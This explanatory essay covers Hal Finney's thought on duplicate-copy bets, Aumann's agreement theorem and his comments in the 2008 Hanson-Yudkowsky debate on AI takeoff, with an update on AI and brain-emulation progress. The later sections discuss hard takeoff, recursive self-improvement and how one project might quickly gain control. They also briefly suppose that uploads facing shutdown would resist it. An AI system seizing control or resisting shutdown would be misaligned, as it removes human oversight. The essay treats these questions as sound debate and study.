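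Finney's solution depended on when the bet is paid. If payment comes after the copying and each copy receives $10, the bet is good. If it comes before, the two copies must share the $10, because the machine doesn't duplicate possessions. The bet then offers a 2/3 chance of winning $5 and a 1/3 chance of losing $15, an average loss of $1.67. He also considered a kiss as the prize, worth $10 to whoever remembers it. That bet is favorable even if the kiss comes before the copying, because both copies keep the memory.

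Maloney asked why he should care that a copy of him was walking around with $10. He expected to be only one person afterward and wanted to know his chances of being one who saw heads. The bet can't be used to work out those chances, because someone who puts the chance of heads at 1/2 and adds up the gains of everybody who will exist makes the same decisions as Finney. With payment after copying, that person expects to gain $2.50, which is half of $20 minus half of $15. With payment before copying, they expect to lose $2.50, which is half of $10 minus half of $15.

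Finney had discussed a more extreme case on the Extropians list in September 1997. In it, you bet on a thousand-to-one longshot overnight and arrange for a million copies of yourself to be made if you win. Finney asked whether you would wake up convinced that you had won. If you count copies, you should be about 99.9 percent sure. He also asked whether people should make lots of copies of themselves when good things happen. He regarded such questions as practical, at least for the future, and wrote in April 2005 that uploads would have to deal with possible duplication every day.

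Dai eventually gave up the theory. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, imagined that a mad scientist has uploaded you and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a ten-sided die shows 0. If it does, he makes 90 copies of you before you answer, and all of them must give the same answer. If you count copies, you should be 91 percent sure that the die shows 0. But your family gets the support nine times out of ten if you answer "not 0", so Dai would give that answer.

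Finney replied that you would choose the same way even if the copies ran for days and became 91 different people. In that case he found it compelling to think that you were in the larger group, but you would still ignore this for your family's sake. So he thought the choice didn't show that the probability was wrong. Dai asked why anyone should bother with a probability they end up ignoring. Dai's approach, which considers only the outcomes a person cares about, is the better guide to decisions and also handles Maloney's bet, but it doesn't answer Maloney's question about what he should expect to see.

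### Aumann's theorem

Finney also used duplicates to think about an ordinary problem, what to do when somebody equally sensible disagrees with you. The economist Robert Aumann had proved a theorem about this in 1976. It applies to two people with the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information, who revise those probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Under these conditions the two estimates must be equal, even if they have different evidence and never describe it to each other.

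Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explained the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. Suppose it is common knowledge that John thinks there is a 70 percent chance it was a Ford and Mary thinks 40 percent. In every situation that fits this common knowledge, John has some good reason to say 70 percent, so a person who knew only that one of these situations was real should also say 70 percent. The same reasoning applied to Mary gives 40 percent. But one person with one prior and one piece of information can't have two estimates, so the disagreement is impossible.

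Cowen and Hanson thanked Finney for his comments on the paper. He had been questioning Hanson about this work since May 2001, when Hanson said that he and his co-author took no position on which of the theorem's assumptions fails in real life. Finney was surprised, because their paper seemed to argue strongly against the assumption that people seek the truth. Hanson conceded the point the next day.

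On extropy-chat in March 2005, Finney argued that two people who disagree come from the same world and the same evolutionary process, and that their estimates differ because they have received different information. He asked Russell Wallace, who disagreed with Yudkowsky, whether he would have reached Yudkowsky's estimate if he had had Yudkowsky's experiences. Wallace said no, because beliefs also depend on genes and on the experiences that form a personality. Wallace's answer explains why people differ, but it doesn't give either person a reason to think that his own genes lead to truer beliefs.

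Finney replied with a thought experiment that removed those differences. A magical machine duplicates you, and you and your copy study a question separately for a year. When you meet, one of you puts the probability at 1/10 and the other at 9/10. You could just as easily have been the other one, so Finney thought you would have to treat both estimates equally, and that the two of you would eventually agree even if you could exchange only numbers.

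The probability the copies should agree on depends on where they started, so it need not be the midpoint of their estimates. If both started at 1/2 and found independent evidence, the evidence cancels out and both copies should return to 1/2. If both started at 1/10, the copy still at 1/10 has learned nothing on balance while the other has found strong evidence, so both should end at 9/10.

### "Agreeing to Agree"

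Finney introduced the theorem to readers of Overcoming Bias in December 2006 with *Agreeing to Agree*, where he called it probably the most interesting, surprising and challenging result in the study of human bias. He wrote that it is obviously wrong as a description of how people behave, because they disagree persistently and treat "agreeing to disagree" as a sign of respect. He suspected that this was often just politeness, and that at some level each person thinks the other is not arguing in good faith.

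Finney was more interested in how people react to the theorem as advice. They readily admit to overconfidence in general, but look for loopholes when told that their side of a particular dispute is probably no better than the other. He said the theorem had made him less committed to his own positions. When he remained unpersuaded, he now recognized that holding his ground required seeing the other person as irrational and biased.

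A reader called Monty objected that two honest people might look at a printed digit and see different things. If one sees a 0 and the other a 1, must each give up the evidence of his own eyes? Suppose the digit is equally likely to be either, the person who sees 0 reads such digits correctly 70 percent of the time, the person who sees 1 does so 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The odds in favor of 1 are 3 to 7 from the first person's reading and 9 to 1 from the second's. Multiplied together, they are 27 to 7, so once both people know this, both should assign a probability of about 79 percent to 1.

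Finney considered the harder case in which neither person knows how good a look the other got. If both defer and switch, they still disagree, but each has learned that the other wasn't very sure, which may lead one of them to switch back. If each knows only his own reliability and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100 percent, he should switch when his own is below the average of 75 percent. If the person who sees 0 is 60 percent reliable and the person who sees 1 is 70 percent reliable, both switch. Each then knows that the other's reliability is between 50 and 75 percent, with an average of 62.5. The first person is below that average and stays with 1, while the second is above it and goes back to 1, so they agree without having explained anything.

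Finney thought that if both had a clear look and neither would switch after several rounds, each should begin to suspect that one of them, possibly himself, had suffered some strange failure of vision.

Differing priors are a bigger problem. Finney called common priors the most notable loophole, but argued that later extensions of the theorem had made the exceptions harder to use as excuses. This is true of several assumptions. Cowen and Hanson describe versions in which people are not perfectly rational, or are only fairly confident of each other's opinions, but they single out common priors as the assumption that makes a big difference. People with different priors can share all their evidence and still disagree. If one person gives a claim a 10 percent chance and another gives it 90, and both accept evidence that favors it by 3 to 1, they end at 25 and 96 percent.

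Cowen and Hanson left open which differences in priors are rational and asked whether people live up to the standards they apply to others. They concluded that most don't. People seem to have priors that favor themselves, and they disapprove of such priors in others. In one survey they cite, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. This supports Finney's suspicion about overconfidence, but it doesn't show that overconfidence causes every lasting disagreement.

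One commenter objected that the theorem doesn't show what anyone should do, and reported a simulation in which agreeing made people less accurate on average. Agreement can have that effect. If the 90 percent reader always gave in to the 70 percent reader, they would never disagree, but they would be right only 70 percent of the time. Finney was asking people to weigh how good the other person's information was rather than give in, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that real people will judge this well.

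Finney had also cited a related result, that rational people won't bet against each other because someone's willingness to take your bet is evidence that you are wrong. A reader named Chris replied that people trade for many other reasons, such as needing cash or reducing a risk they already face. Finney asked him whether rational people would still bet $50 on a weekend football game, which narrowed the dispute to bets where those reasons rarely apply. A farmer who sells wheat in advance may agree with the buyer about next year's price and just want to avoid the risk, but two friends who bet on a game usually disagree about who will win, unless they are betting for fun.

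### Arguing with a duplicate

Hanson later described a case much like Finney's in *Agree with Yesterday’s Duplicate*. In it, a Star Trek transporter made a copy of you yesterday, and the two of you have since read material from opposite sides of a controversy, such as who was most responsible for a war. Each found their own material fairly persuasive. Hanson thought you should try as hard as possible to agree, because you have almost no reason to think your copy's biases are worse than yours.

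Finney offered his own version and explained how the copies might decide which of them should change his estimate. If your year of research had produced weaker evidence than you expected, your copy was probably luckier, and you should adopt his estimate. If it had produced unusually strong evidence, you should keep yours. You should still each defend your findings so that all the evidence came out, while privately accepting that the other might well be right. Finney thought this was fine as long as you were honest about it, and that it might be the best way to pool information.

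A commenter answered that this was honest in the everyday sense but not in the sense that Aumann's theorem requires. People usually argue for what they want others to believe and hide their doubts, so discounting what they say is rational. The commenter suspected that this limits the theorem in practice as much as irrationality does.

Cowen and Hanson's paper contains a partial reply. If Mary thinks there is a 5 percent chance that John is misleading her, her estimate should be a weighted average, with 95 percent of the weight on what she would believe if he were honest. A small doubt about honesty therefore justifies only a small disagreement. But in an ordinary argument, the chance that someone is overstating his case is often much higher than 5 percent. Few debaters say openly how sure they are, and Finney's method works best between people who do.

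Yudkowsky cited "Agreeing to Agree" in "Is That Your True Rejection?" (2008), an essay about how people often reject a claim for reasons other than the ones they give. If so, two people can answer each other's stated reasons without getting closer to agreement.

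## At Overcoming Bias, 2006–2009: brain emulations, AI and the speed of takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky, whom Finney knew from the Extropians list, spent much of 2008 debating how fast machines would overtake people and whether a single project could end up in control. Finney joined in the comments. Participants used **foom**, or hard takeoff, to mean that one AI system improves itself from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly.

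Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, dated the blog debate to June through December 2008 and reported on a live rematch at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that whoever first achieved an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. An intelligence explosion is a runaway growth in intelligence as machines improve themselves or design their successors. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. Yudkowsky's audience votes fell from 45 to 32 over the debate and Hanson's from 40 to 33, which put Hanson ahead. Hanson thought the result probably showed little about him, because contrarians usually win such debates.

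### Hanson's case for uploads first

Hanson had worked out much of his side fourteen years before the blog debate, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He started from the possibility that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest engineering tasks people will ever face. In that case, computers would match the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program them to think. Meanwhile, researchers might learn to model small parts of the brain, such as cells or the connections between them, well enough to predict how each part responds to its neighbors. If they could also record every part of one person's brain and how the parts connect, a computer could run the whole model without anyone understanding how it thinks. Hanson compared this to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if he knows the language it is written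 in.

The economic consequences come mostly from copying. Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and will agree to a new copy of herself whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy could borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan from its wages. Copies would keep appearing until the wage fell close to the lowest that any such lawyer would accept. Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves on these terms, a few willing ones would be enough to push the wage down that far.

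Suppose that 1,000 lawyers earn $100,000 each and that one upload is willing to work for $10,000. If clients would hire 20,000 lawyers at the lower price, total wages double, from $100 million to $200 million, while each lawyer earns a tenth of the old wage. Hanson expected wages to fall and total wealth to rise in a similar way across the economy. He concluded that people could all do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them. Whether they would do better depends on what they own. A human lawyer with shares in the companies that make the computers might end up much richer, but one who lived on his wages would need some of that tax money.

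Uploads could also run much faster than people. Hanson calculated that, with molecular-scale computers, a human-shaped body about 7 millimeters tall could hold a brain running some 260 times as fast as ours on about 16 watts. Billions of such people could live and work in one high-rise, if it had enough power and cooling. New uploads would not need a childhood, since a copy could start work at once.

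Hanson brought this scenario into the debate in his post "Emulations Go Foom", which *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom* dates to 22 November 2008. He called the uploads "bots". He expected very fast growth, but spread across an economy of many firms and investors. In the comments he argued that emulation was not intrinsically more winner-take-all than most other technologies that let their owners undercut competitors. He also thought that tools, including AI programs, improve through thousands of small insights. If so, a lab that finds one gains only a little, and it needs other people's insights as much as they need its own.

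### Yudkowsky's case for a machine that improves itself

Yudkowsky expected AI built from scratch, and thought its ability to work on itself made earlier economic growth a poor guide. He posted "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December 2008. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or go foom when turned on itself, and is extremely unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace.

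Yudkowsky's follow-up, "Hard Takeoff", put the difference into two equations. If a researcher of constant ability improves a machine, the machine's ability y might grow in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate of improvement. If the machine does the research, its rate of improvement is proportional to its current ability, so dy/dt = my, and ability grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. He didn't think real growth would follow such a smooth curve. Computers were already improving exponentially with human brains doing the research, and he thought it would be really odd if the curve stayed the same once the computers did the research themselves.

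He had other reasons to expect a jump. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, which he took as weak evidence that general intelligence becomes far more powerful once the last piece is in place. He also thought hardware was far ahead of AI theory. If so, an AI that found the right methods would already have very fast computers to run them on.

A reader objected that m can take any value. If m is 0.35 per year, ability doubles about every two years, and if it is 250, about every day. Both are solutions of the same equation, so we can't tell from the equation whether to expect a foom. Yudkowsky argued that the range of possible speeds is enormous and that the part that looks gradual to humans is tiny, a "keyhole" that an AI would almost certainly miss.

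Phil Goetz, another commenter, gave a reason to think an AI would start out inside the keyhole. People would do all the work of improving it at first, possibly for many years, and it would depend on the human economy for parts even after it became very intelligent. This is a good objection to a sudden start, but it does not limit the speed once the machine needs less help. A reader called luzr suggested a limit that might last longer. An AI can form hypotheses quickly, but it still has to test them, and some tests need something like a particle collider.

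Hanson thought the disagreement was about which comparisons to use. He pointed out that new kinds of growth had opened up further ways to grow before, and asked how similar those cases were to an AI changing its own architecture. Yudkowsky thought the earlier cases lacked the crucial feedback loop, and that extrapolating from them was like extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere. Neither man could settle the question from history, since there had never been a machine that redesigned itself.

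### Shulman's emulation project

Carl Shulman, who studied the risks of advanced AI, set out a third position in two guest posts, combining Hanson's uploads with Yudkowsky's fast takeoff. Hanson and Yudkowsky later included both posts in their book of the debate. As *[SEQ RERUN] Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* summarizes the first post, an emulation project could start an intelligence explosion once it could make bots of its own engineers and run them faster than human speed. The bots could also find new ways for the project to get money and other resources.

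A small lead could become a large one. If the copied engineers run at 100 times human speed, each gets more than eight years of working time in a month. A rival project six months behind would be fifty years behind in engineering time. This assumes that the first project uses the copies to work on its own technology instead of hiring them out. It also assumes that the project has enough computers, since running an emulation 100 times as fast takes roughly 100 times the computing power. The engineers would still have to wait for new chips and laboratory results, which would arrive at ordinary speed.

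Much depends on which technology arrives last. If understanding of brain cells comes last, fast computers will already be plentiful, and the first project to succeed could run many copies at once, as Shulman's argument requires. If computing power comes last, the first uploads will be slow and expensive, which gives competitors time to catch up.

Shulman also asked Hanson whether governments would knowingly permit private and uncontrolled development of a technology with such consequences. Hanson answered that governments leave most electronics largely unregulated, and that Shulman had to show why the effects would be so much stronger in this case. Hanson's own scenario partly shows why, since emulations threaten to push wages in most trades down to what a copy needs to live on, and few electronic products threaten to do that.

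In his second post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman considered what would happen to uploads who rented the hardware they ran on. If someone trained a more productive upload, its copies could outbid the others for the hardware, and those who failed to pay would be shut down. He doubted that uploads who expected this would leave the system in place. Hanson replied in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that farming had once seemed repugnant to hunters, and industry to farmers, but the places that adopted them had done so well that others converted or lost out.

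### Finney's comments

There is little evidence of Finney's part in the debate. The book reprints only its authors' comments, and the blog's current pages omit commenters' names, so the safest way to identify a comment as his is to find a reply that quotes him or addresses him by name. Two comments from late 2008 meet that standard or come close.

In the discussion under "Emulations Go Foom", a commenter named Tim wrote that the whole idea of emulated brains seemed like a joke to him. He expected emulations to have negligible economic value because engineered minds would take the jobs. Someone gave him seven reasons to take the scenario seriously. One was that a good chance of brain emulation within some period limits how long business as usual can last. Another was that Hanson and others had worked on the subject carefully and at length, so it was important to understand how they could disagree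 with Tim.

The comment that is very probably Finney's has no name on it, but Hanson's answer comes next, deals with the same question and begins with "Hal". The commenter suspected that many people shared Tim's skepticism. Hanson's view of this scenario, the commenter wrote, seemed to be an outlier among futurists and computer scientists, just as Yudkowsky's expectation of a fast takeoff was arguably an outlier among AI researchers. Yudkowsky had expressed doubts about whether his position was an outlier, and the commenter wondered whether Hanson had similar doubts about his own.

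Hanson told Finney that he saw two kinds of opinion, one about whether emulation is likely and one about its social consequences if it happens. Most of the brain researchers he had happened to meet seemed to think it would be feasible within a century, so he didn't think he was an outlier on feasibility. Almost nobody else had detailed opinions about the consequences, so there was hardly anyone to compare him with on that question.

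This distinction is useful, but it doesn't address the point Tim had attacked him on. Emulation could be feasible within a century and still arrive decades after de novo AI, in which case engineered minds might already be doing the work that Hanson expected uploads to do. Brain researchers aren't especially well placed to judge which will come first, because that depends just as much on how fast AI advances. The lack of other detailed opinions doesn't help Hanson much either. He may have noticed something important that others had missed, or people who doubted the premise may have seen no reason to work out its consequences.

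Finney took Aumann's theorem seriously, so for him the question concerned more than reputation. If most informed people reject a view, that is some evidence against it, unless its holder has reason to think they know less or have thought about it less carefully. Hanson could fairly say that others had thought less carefully than he had about the consequences of emulation.

Finney's other comment is easier to attribute, because Yudkowsky quoted it under the name "Finney" when he answered a batch of comments on "Recursive Self-Improvement". In that post, Yudkowsky had given an example of a task a self-improving AI might set itself: writing a better algorithm for storing, associating to and retrieving memories. Finney asked whether this task was well defined and whether there was a clear metric for "better". In 1998, he had raised much the same difficulty about machines that design better machines.

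The question matters for memory, for example, because one system might be faster, another might hold more, and a third might be better at finding an old experience that is relevant to a new problem but doesn't resemble it on the surface. These goals conflict. A system that returns fewer irrelevant memories will usually miss more relevant ones too. An AI that judged its memory by speed alone could keep making it faster while getting worse at everything it uses memory for.

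In his 1998 reply to Finney, Yudkowsky had defined superhuman intelligence by its capability to remake the world, which doesn't help in choosing between two memory algorithms. In 2008 he gave Finney a more specific answer. He said a reasonably sophisticated Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed to have goals that are good for people, would have something like an internal economy. Its currency would be expected utilons, units of how much the AI values the outcomes it expects. The AI would know which other tasks its memory contributes to and why they matter, so it could judge a new algorithm by what it adds to all of them. If a change improves planning by 3 units but uses computing time worth 2 units elsewhere, the AI should make the change, for a net gain of 1 unit.

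That gives Finney a measure, at least in principle, and it improves on testing each module separately because it includes the effects of one part on the others. But the numbers are hard to work out, because an AI would have to predict how a change to its memory affects everything that depends on memory, including tasks it hasn't met yet. Yudkowsky granted part of this, writing that without such insight an AI would find it harder to rewrite itself, and human programmers would probably have to push its development along. He was therefore describing an AI that already understands itself quite well, and he didn't say how long one would take to get that far.

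Finney did not say in either comment whether he expected uploads or de novo AI to come first, or how fast he expected a takeoff to be. His remark that both men's views were outliers was about what other people believed. His question about the metric raises a difficulty for the fast scenario, but someone who expected that scenario could also have asked it. In 1996 he had thought it very uncertain whether either technology would arrive within three decades, but that doesn't tell us what he thought twelve years later.

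### Brain emulation and AI research by 2026

De novo AI has since moved far ahead of emulation. For that reason, the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats Hanson's scenario from the 2008 debate as less likely than it once seemed. Nobody has emulated a human brain. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), the MICrONS Consortium, a group of neuroscience laboratories, published a map of about one cubic millimeter of a mouse's brain. That volume contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive. A human brain has more than a million times the volume, and besides a map of its connections, Hanson's uploads would require a model of how each part changes as it interacts with the others.

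AI systems now help write software, including software used to build AI, which is a partial version of the feedback loop Yudkowsky described. How much this speeds up progress depends on what people still have to do. If AI did 12 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 14 percent faster. The gain would be much larger if people only directed the AI's work, since directing a change can take far less time than writing it. Even a large gain wouldn't settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because AI could speed up research at many labs without any one of them getting ahead of the rest.
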